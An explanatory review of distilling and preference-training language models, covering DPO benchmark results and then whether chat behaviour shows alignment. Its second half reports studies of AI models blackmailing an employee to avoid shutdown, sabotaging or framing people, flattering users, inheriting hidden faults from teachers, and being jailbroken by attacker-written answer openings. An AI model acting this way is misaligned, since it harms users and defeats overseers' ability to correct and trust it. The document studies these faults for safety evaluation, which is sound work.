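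One of their chosen examples shows a partial improvement. Asked to add $8,000 for one year and half that amount for the next, the student answered $16,000 before DPO. After DPO, it worked in steps and correctly answered $12,000. When a follow-up question extended the pattern to a third year, it correctly halved $4,000 to get $2,000, but gave the three-year total as $12,000 instead of $14,000.

Three later projects tested students on questions with checked answers before and after DPO. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied Zephyr's recipe to their Tulu 2 models, built from Llama 2. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, trained the same students on five public preference datasets. The best of these was TuluDPO, which covers mathematics and coding as well as general requests. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open family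 of models, including "Think" versions that reason at length before answering.

In the table, the chat rating is the win rate on AlpacaEval for Tulu 2 and on the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 for Olmo 3. Knowledge is accuracy on MMLU. For mathematics and coding, the Olmo rows use AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, and the other rows use GSM8K and HumanEval.

| Student | Chat rating | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding |
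|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2, 7B | 73.9 → 85.1 | 50.4 → 50.7 | 34.0 → 34.5 | 36.9 → 40.0 |
| Tulu 2, 13B | 78.9 → 89.5 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 49.0 → 48.9 |
| Tulu 2, 70B | 86.6 → 95.1 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 73.0 → 71.5 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TuluDPO | | 62.3 → 63.5 | 76.2 → 79.5 | 57.9 → 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TuluDPO | | 72.4 → 73.1 | 71.3 → 76.8 | 72.7 → 80.5 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 43.9 → 50.6 | 74.9 → 74.8 | 69.6 → 74.6 | 67.8 → 75.1 |
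| Olmo 3 Think, 32B | 69.1 → 78.6 | 85.3 → 85.2 | 73.5 → 76.0 | 75.8 → 81.9 |

Preference training barely changed MMLU scores in any of these projects. This is unsurprising, because verdicts on which of two answers is better carry little information about facts. UltraFeedback yields about 61,000 pairs of answers. At one bit per pair, the verdicts total less than 8 kilobytes, although the student also trains on the text of the answers.

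In 2023, mathematics and coding scores changed little, with some rising and others falling, while chat ratings rose by 8 to 11 points. The 2025 recipes improved both mathematics and coding in every row. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench run the student's code, so better presentation can't explain the coding gains.

After preference training, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model also gave answers that were 40% longer, and its score on a test of questions in several languages fell from 53.6 to 35.8. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the mostly English training data caused the drop.

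*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared 14 preference datasets on the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2. Factual knowledge stayed within a point of its starting level with every dataset. With the best one, a version of UltraFeedback, truthfulness rose by 12.7 points, instruction following by 8.6, reasoning by 3.1 and coding by 0.8. But two of the three tests behind the instruction-following score were versions of AlpacaEval, so part of that gain is in ratings.

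Training on human votes from Chatbot Arena had a worse effect. A student trained on the 2024 votes gained 6.5 points in instruction following, but its coding score fell from 45.1 to 37.7 and its safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. In a separate test of prolonged PPO training, AlpacaEval scores kept improving while GSM8K and IFEval scores fell, so developers who watched only the ratings would have kept training.

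Some recent work still relies mainly on ratings. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) mostly evaluates its method on three chat benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) also reports accuracy, and its small models had higher win rates but slightly lower accuracy. Preference training doesn't always raise ratings. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), assessors clearly preferred a model after imitation training, but adding preference pairs produced no statistically significant further gain.

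### Learning from the difference between two answers

Olmo 3's developers used DPO to improve reasoning. They took the winning answers from Qwen3 32B and the losing ones from Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model's answer was better without having a judge compare them. They also tried fine-tuning the student on the winning answers alone. The table shows the results for a development version of the 7-billion-parameter student. The last column is the share of the gap with Qwen3 32B that DPO closed.

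| Test | Before | Imitating the winners | DPO | Qwen3 32B | Gap closed by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 | 80.3 | 51% |
| AIME 2025 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 | 71.0 | 61% |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 89.6 | 25% |
| GPQA | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 | 64.7 | 17% |
| MMLU | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 88.8 | −5% |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 | 87.4 | −58% |

Training the Olmo student to imitate the preferred answers made it worse on every test, while training it with DPO to prefer them over the rejected answers improved its mathematics, coding and science. Similarly, imitating the answers GPT-4 preferred had earlier lowered the Zephyr student's MT-Bench rating from 6.64 to 6.19. The Olmo developers suspect that the preferred answers, which came from Qwen3 32B, were weaker than the data their student had already learned from. DPO may have avoided this problem because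 its loss depends on how the preferred and rejected answers differ. Both came from Qwen3 models, so they probably shared many habits of style, which would largely cancel out in the loss.

The preference-trained student also solved more AIME problems when it had up to 32 attempts at each, so DPO did more than make it more reliable on problems it already solved often. DPO may still have made the student more likely to find solutions that it had previously found very rarely. The developers chose their training settings partly based on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates the results somewhat. But the gains of 4.7 to 7.5 points on AIME and LiveCodeBench are far larger than the random variation the developers measured.

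The winning answers need not come from a stronger model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on pairs whose winners came from Llama 3.2 3B. The student gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, although Llama 3.2 3B was worse than the student at that test. The student can't have copied mathematical ability that its source lacked. It must have learned from the pairs which direction to move in, which fits the view that training can bring out ability a student already has. When the winners came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model instead, the student did slightly better on average than one trained on Tulu 3's original pairs, which relied on much stronger models.

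### When verdicts teach an ability

Preference training can improve abilities as well as ratings. One such ability is following instructions, which IFEval measures with programs that check, for example, whether an answer has the required number of words. TuluDPO raised the Llama student's IFEval score from 72.5 to 80.4 and the Qwen student's from 68.1 to 78.0. Preference training could also teach the ability to admit ignorance. Kang and colleagues' experiments with rewards showed that a model learns to decline questions it can't answer if declining scores better than a wrong guess, and a judge could apply the same rule when choosing between two answers.

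A change of style can itself improve accuracy. In 2024 experiments, Ivison and colleagues found that models trained with PPO were far more likely than those trained with DPO to work through mathematics problems step by step without being asked. They suggest this explains PPO's advantage in reasoning.

The quality of the preference judgments matters most where answers can be right or wrong. PPO with a 13-billion-parameter reward model raised Tulu 2's GSM8K score from 46% to 53%, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 58%. Using GSM8K's own training questions as prompts raised it to 62%. The larger reward model hardly changed most other scores. Djuhera and colleagues found a similar pattern with a code dataset, where faults such as syntax errors can make the better answer easy to identify. Training on this dataset raised the Llama student's HumanEval score from 57.9 to 70.7, more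 than any other dataset did, but lowered its score on a set of school science questions from 55.0 to 45.1.

Many public preference pairs have questionable labels. In the four general datasets that Djuhera and colleagues examined, an independent reward model agreed with the recorded choice only 70–80% of the time. They combined the best pairs from all five datasets into a collection that was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and produced better results on the main benchmarks.

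Developers can also check answers directly instead of relying on a judge's opinion. After DPO, Olmo 3's developers used reinforcement learning in which they compared mathematical answers with a key, ran code and tested whether the model had followed instructions. A judge model scored only general chat. When they extended this stage from 750 steps to 2,300 for the 32-billion-parameter model, it became more capable by most of the checked measures. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and its IFEval score from 89.0 to 93.8, but its AlpacaEval rating, which comes from a judge model, fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

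### Training on pairs with matched style

Researchers could separate gains in ability from gains in ratings by training copies of one student on preference pairs with different mixtures of style and correctness. *Tulu 3* (2024) is a suitable starting point because it released a checkpoint from each stage of training, including the one just before DPO.

The first copy would learn from ordinary pairs, in which a judge had picked the winner and the answers differed in both style and content. The second would learn from pairs containing a right and a wrong answer to a question with a known solution, rewritten to match in length, layout and tone. The third would learn from pairs of correct answers that differed only in style, with the answer in the judge's favourite style as the winner. All three would use the same prompts, number of pairs and value of β. The researchers would have to check the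 answers again after rewriting, since a rewrite can correct an error or introduce one.

They would then test each copy on unfamiliar questions with verified answers and have raters compare its answers with the original student's. If ordinary preference training mainly improves presentation, the third copy should show most of the first copy's rise in ratings, and neither should become much more accurate. If training on the verdicts improves competence, the first and second copies should become more accurate, and the third should not. If the third copy did become more accurate, that would mean the preferred style itself had helped the student use what it knew.

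## Whether a student that talks like an aligned model is aligned

A model is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Developers usually look for this first in conversation, where they can see whether a model is polite, is honest and declines dangerous requests. A student can pick up these habits from a well-behaved teacher's answers, just as it picks up the teacher's use of lists and summary paragraphs. Researchers disagree about how much a student's conversation shows about its behaviour elsewhere, for example when it runs a company's email account on its own.

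### Conversation as evidence of alignment

Most of what a chatbot does is reply to users. If it replies kindly and accurately to a user in distress, or refuses to give a user a poison recipe, it has behaved as its developers intended and the user benefits, even if it learned to do so by copying a teacher model.

Gudibande and colleagues found that the Berkeley students, which had gained little accuracy from ChatGPT, were much less toxic than their starting models. They tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead language models into abusive language, and scored the responses with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. More imitation data reduced toxicity further. The students became less toxic because they learned to decline in the way OpenAI had deliberately trained ChatGPT to do. They learned this from ordinary conversations, so their developers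 did not have to collect their own safety data.

The toxicity test, a short prompt and a written reply, was close to what the students had copied. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which training and test had little in common. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional scenarios in which it worked as an agent with tools and a goal. In each, it could reach the goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one, Claude read emails revealing that an employee named Kyle planned to shut it down and was having an affair.

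The researchers then fine-tuned the model on chats, without tools, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas but never faced one itself. Training on about 3 million tokens of this advice cut the model's average rate of misbehaviour in the three scenarios from 22% to about zero. When the trained model considered blackmailing Kyle, it listed its options, called blackmail manipulative and unethical, and chose to accept the shutdown.

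Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice it was trained on. It drafted each answer with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why, then rewrote the draft with the relevant passage in view. This was a kind of self-distillation, since the teacher was the same model with better guidance. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the student still misbehaved 19% of the time. Both versions gave the student advice in a helpful tone, so tone alone can't explain the improvement.

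Kutasov and colleagues showed that training on conversation can improve conduct. This does not establish that good conversation predicts good conduct, because a student could give excellent advice either because it learned the principles behind it or because it learned what such advice sounds like.

### Good behaviour that stops at the edge of the chat

The Claude 4 models show that a model can talk like an aligned model in chat and still act harmfully in other settings. Anthropic trained them to be harmless almost entirely on ordinary chats without tools. This had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat, but Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail when it had tools and a goal.

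Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: the safety training might have rewarded the wrong behaviour, training in other skills might have had bad side effects, or the safety training might not have covered such situations. They concluded that the gap in coverage was largely responsible, and that the model had fallen back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. With a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

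When a student is trained only on a teacher's chats, the imitation loss contains no term for situations that never occur in them. Two students can therefore match the teacher equally well in conversation but act differently once they have tools. If the student started from a model that had only been pretrained, it also has no earlier safety training that could shape its behavior in those situations.

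### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Even within conversation, a refusal can be a matter of form. Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), compared the safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the pretrained models they came from. For a harmful request x and an answer y, they measured how far the two models' predictions differed at each position t:

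D( π_safe(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The safety-trained models' predictions differed greatly from those of the pretrained models at the first few tokens of a response, but only slightly after that. Safety training had mainly taught the models to open with words such as "I cannot", after which even a pretrained model tends to continue with a refusal. If an attacker supplied a cooperative opening instead, the safety-trained model often went on to give the harmful answer.

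An ordinary test would miss this. Suppose, for example, that a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and never helps after such an opening, but helps 90% of the time after a cooperative one. It will answer only 0.9% of harmful requests typed in the normal way, but 90% of those where an attacker writes a cooperative opening to the model's response. A student can easily copy the refusal openings, because they are among the most repetitive phrases in a teacher's text.

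Later research has partly explained the weakness and reduced it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes it to the fact that each token a language model writes has to fit what came before, so a model that has begun to comply tends to keep complying. It argues that training should teach a model to recognise harm and recover at any point in an answer.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) arranged preference training in stages. Compared with ordinary direct preference optimization, this raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe answers from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale, and the models better resisted answer openings written by an attacker. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead had the model assess the request before committing to an answer. Its effect on the model's predictions was spread over the whole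 assessment and peaked near the decision. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the safety training of current models as shallow, so a new student's refusals need testing beyond their first words.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which many poorly aligned reasoning models correctly identified harmful requests. Their internal activity showed a strong tendency to refuse through most of the reasoning, but this tendency dropped sharply just before the answer. A student could therefore produce a long, responsible-looking reasoning trace and still give the harmful answer.

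### Safety tests of distilled students

The clearest way to test whether distillation harms safety is to compare a student with the model it started from. Most of DeepSeek's R1 students don't suit this test because they started as pretrained models or mathematics specialists, which had little safety training to lose. The 70-billion-parameter student is more useful because it started as a version of Llama 3.3 that Meta had already trained for safety. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues found that this student was less safe than Llama 3.3.

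A Chinese group tested models in Chinese before and after distillation and found a similar decline (*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, 2025). The group then gave the students further safety training, which made them considerably safer with no notable loss of reasoning ability. Evidently, a distilled model can be safe and still reason well if its developer works on both.

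These comparisons can't show that the students picked up a lack of caution from R1. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, whatever the source of the data. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to train another copy of Llama 3.3 on equally long traces from a safer teacher.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It said that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and are unlikely to retain the protections that American companies build against uses such as developing biological weapons. Its announcement reported no safety tests of the companies' models.

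There are good reasons to expect a student to lose some of its teacher's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the campaigns to distill Claude concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning, where Claude has little reason to refuse. A distiller can also delete any refusals from the data before training. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, which the student can't copy because it has no access to them.

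But the loss is not inevitable. The Berkeley students learned refusals from ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, so a distiller who keeps such conversations can pass on at least the outward habit of refusing. A company can also train its student for safety after distillation. The student's behaviour will reflect the data its developer chooses to collect, which may differ from what the teacher's developer wanted. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write politically acceptable alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those subjects.

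### Behaviour passed on by a misbehaving teacher

A student can also inherit faults that its developer tried to filter out. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research update from June 2026, investigated two such faults in Gemini models, a tendency to blackmail in a modified version of the scenario involving Kyle and a refusal to believe that the year was 2026.

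The researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and trained copies of the Gemini 3 Flash base model on different models' answers to them. The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed both faults, but the one trained on Olmo's original answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, did not. Since the prompts were the same, the difference must have come from the answers.

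Removing suspicious examples barely reduced the blackmail. For 540 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's answer, Olmo's answer or both involved role play. When the researchers dropped those prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the student still blackmailed. When they kept the prompts but replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's, the blackmail largely disappeared. They suggest that Gemini often blackmails because it readily plays a role, and that a student that learns this readiness also learns to blackmail. They could not tell why the student still blackmailed without the role-play prompts. Milder examples among the remaining answers may have been enough, or the student may have inferred from those answers what kind of assistant it should be.

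One result especially challenges the practice of judging a student by its refusals. The student's blackmail rate rose when the researchers trained it on Gemini's answers to just 89 safety-related prompts that Gemini or the original teachers had refused, and on Olmo's answers to everything else. The data would have looked harmless to a reviewer. The size of the effect is uncertain because blackmail results varied a good deal between training runs.

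Students behaved differently from their teachers, blackmailing more often and doubting the date less often. Their tendency to express distress after repeated criticism depended little on which model had written the answers.

### Subliminal learning

In those experiments, the teacher's answers could have contained visible hints of its faults. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a trait can pass to a student through data that seems unrelated to it. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Number lists from a misaligned teacher also made a student more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

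The effect depended on the starting model. It mostly vanished when the teacher and student came from different ones. A simplified form of the mathematics shows why. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start from, and suppose that acquiring the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some set of prompts change with the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one small step towards those outputs, with step size η and squared error as the loss, changes its parameters by

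η Jᵀ J Δ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · (η Jᵀ J Δ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher acquired its trait by taking a small step that reduced some loss, the student's step will not increase that loss and will usually reduce it. If the student starts from a different model, a different matrix replaces the first J, and the overlap can have either sign. The argument covers only one small step, and real training takes many, but it explains why filtering the text may not be enough.

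Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a safety fault gets through. They weakened the refusals of two chat models by altering their internal activity while they wrote, without retraining them. Each weakened model answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on those answers. A control student learned from answers the teacher had written normally. GPT-4.1 then judged how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered unsafely. The share passed on is

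(student − control student) / (weakened teacher − normal teacher)

The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses. A more negative setting weakens the teacher's refusals more.

| Setting | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Passed on | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal) | 1 | 2 | | 4 | 6 | |
| −0.10 | 14 | 1 | −8% | 23 | 12 | 32% |
| −0.15 | 45 | 5 | 7% | 59 | 25 | 35% |
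| −0.20 | 94 | 25 | 25% | 83 | 41 | 44% |
| −0.25 | 97 | 33 | 32% | 92 | 60 | 61% |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost almost all its refusals, while the Qwen student steadily became less safe. Neither student had seen a harmful request during training. The control students hardly changed, so fine-tuning by itself did little damage here.

Calling this subliminal may be an overstatement, because a teacher with weakened refusals might also leave out warnings or agree more eagerly when it answers harmless questions, and a student could learn from those visible differences. Konig and colleagues did not test whether disturbing the teacher's activity in a random direction has the same effect. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's responses to the harmful requests were garbled.

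Subliminal learning is a practical risk for a company distilling its own models, which often share a starting model. The risk is smaller for a company distilling a competitor's model, but blackmail still carried over from Google DeepMind's teacher to its student even though the two had different starting models.

### Claims to be the teacher

Students sometimes identify themselves as their teachers. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. This doesn't prove distillation, because pretraining data from the web contains many ChatGPT conversations, and a model could learn the behavior from those.

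Controlled experiments show that distillation can cause a student to claim that it belongs to its teacher's model family. In a 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned three students on 1,000 answers by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared them with students trained on human answers to the same prompts. Training on a teacher's answers raised the rate of such claims by 17 percentage points on average. The effect varied widely, and Qwen became less likely to call itself GPT after learning from GPT-4o.

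The researchers then had each teacher imitate one of the others and removed any mention of a model's identity from the answers. According to a classifier, the students' writing moved 10.6 points towards the imitated model, but their claims to be that model rose by only 0.3 points. For example, a student trained on Gemini's imitation of Claude would typically write more like Claude but be no more likely to say it was Claude. DeepSeek-V3.1 was a partial exception.

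Writing style and claimed identity therefore pass to a student at least partly through different features of the text. A developer can't infer from either how the student will behave. A student may introduce itself as Claude without having had any of Claude's other training, and it may have learned to say it has honest values the same way it learned the name.

### When users liked a model that behaved badly

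OpenAI discovered in April 2025 that relying on users' approval could also lead developers to make a model behave worse. On April 25 it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them, praising poor ideas and agreeing with almost anything. OpenAI later said that the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

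The update's results on OpenAI's usual automatic tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The checks OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model did not include a test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

OpenAI traced part of the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A user who gets praise for a bad business plan may well click thumbs-up, and any harm comes later, when nobody is collecting ratings.

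The episode is a stronger argument against using approval as a measure than against looking at conversation, because the fault appeared in conversation and the expert testers sensed it there. But it also shows that a model can seem friendlier while becoming less aligned. A student trained on that version's answers would have copied the flattery, and ordinary users might have preferred the flattery in comparisons.

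### Whether alignment training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues found that whether good behaviour spreads from training to new situations depends on the training. If it always spread, a copied manner would matter less. They first trained on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like the test, in which Claude always declined to misbehave, and this lowered the average misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which Claude also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

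The advice chats achieved the same result with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The two kinds of training differed more in separate automated audits, which covered a wide range of other situations. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while the model trained on advice performed best on the overall measure. Among Anthropic's released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

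Training on the test is therefore harmful, because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the underlying fault. Kutasov and colleagues think explaining why an action is right works better than showing the action alone, though they say they don't fully understand their results. They mainly tested two sizes of Claude, and other companies' models may respond differently.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who worked at the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

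Other work is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods against ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with attacks on safety training. The best methods also worked on a benchmark held back from the search, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Public benchmarks could already measure all ten faults. The results therefore show that fixes for known faults can carry over to new tests and larger models, but they are weaker evidence about faults nobody has thought to test for.

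### How much a passed test should change one's mind

The value of a test depends on how often a badly aligned student would pass it too. Suppose a student is either aligned or a mere imitator that has learned only to talk like an aligned model. Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is aligned after it passes a test:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | imitator)

For illustration, if aligned students pass a conversation test 95% of the time and imitators pass it 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. A pass then raises the probability that a student is aligned from 50% to about 51%. If 90% of aligned students and 30% of imitators pass a second test, on situations that the student could not have copied, the ratio is 3, and a pass raises the probability from 50% to 75%. The second test is much more informative, even though aligned students fail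 it twice as often.

Additional conversation tests add evidence slowly. A student would have to pass 21 independent tests to raise the probability that it is aligned from 50% to above 75%. In practice the tests would not be independent, since an imitator that has learned a polite and careful manner will tend to pass them all.

A failed conversation test is more informative than a passed one. If an aligned student fails 5% of the time and a student that only imitates an aligned model fails 10% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that a student is aligned from 50% to 33%, while a pass raises it only to 51%. Conversation tests are therefore useful for rejecting bad students, but they give little reason to trust the students that pass.

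The second test also loses its value if similar cases get into the training data. If this raises the imitators' pass rate from 30% to 80%, a pass raises the probability that a student is aligned from 50% to only 53%. Kutasov and colleagues' training on test-like scenarios had an effect of this kind. A pass also means less when aligned students are rare. If only one student in ten is aligned, passing the original second test raises the probability from 10% to only 25%.

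### Tests on situations a student could not have copied

Developers can look for situations where an aligned student and an imitator would probably act differently. The most direct approach is to give the student tools and record its actions, such as the messages it sends and the files it changes. The scenario should offer a tempting shortcut that the instructions don't mention. A second version without the shortcut would show whether the student can do the task.

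A weak student may look safe because it fails to see the shortcut. Google DeepMind found that the finished Olmo 3 almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so its clean record says little about its values. A better measure counts only the runs in which a model noticed:

misbehaviour when tempted = runs with misbehaviour / runs in which the model noticed the opportunity

Suppose one student detects a chance to misbehave in 5 of 100 runs and takes it in 4, while another detects a chance in 80 and takes it in 8. The first misbehaves half as often overall, but it does so in 80% of the runs where it detects a chance, compared with 10% for the second. The first student could become far more dangerous if it detects more chances as it becomes more capable.

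Noticing is hard to measure if a model doesn't write down its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Testers may increasingly need to examine a model's internal activity as well as its text.

A tester can also pressure the student by repeating a refused request, claiming special authority, threatening to replace it, or writing the first words of a harmful answer. A student that has learned only how refusals begin should comply much more often than one whose training covered the whole answer. The tester should also include legitimate requests that sound alarming, because a model that refuses everything under pressure isn't doing what its users intend.

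Testers can also compare a student's advice with its conduct by asking it what a person should do in a dilemma, then putting it in the same dilemma with tools. If the student advises correctly in 95 cases out of 100 but acts on that advice in only 60 of them, it contradicts its own correct advice 37% of the time, and a conversation test would miss this. Kutasov and colleagues found a smaller inconsistency by asking Claude models questions about values in two ways. The models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers about what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

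Unfamiliar moral questions can show whether a student has learned more than the usual verdicts. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Haas and colleagues warn that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data, so good answers to familiar questions can't show competence.

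One suggested test of moral competence uses cases that resemble a familiar one but differ in a morally relevant way. For example, a man might donate sperm to his son so that the son can have a child. A model that only matches patterns may object to incest, although the case involves none. A competent model would discuss relevant concerns, such as the effect on the child of having a grandfather who is also the biological father.

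Testers learn more from changing one detail of a case at a time than from asking a student to explain its verdict, because a student can copy explanations as easily as verdicts. The verdict should change when the detail is morally relevant, such as whether a person consented, and stay the same when it isn't, such as the person's name. A student that has copied its teacher's reasoning can still pass if that reasoning now guides its answers. The advice experiment suggests this is possible, since a model trained to explain ethical choices to users also made better choices itself.

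For a distilled student, these tests work best if the testers can search the distillation data and exclude anything similar. They should also run each test on the starting model and the teacher. If the student acts well only where the data contained examples, it has probably copied the behaviour case by case. If it acts well in unfamiliar cases where its starting model did not, it has gained something broader from its teacher.
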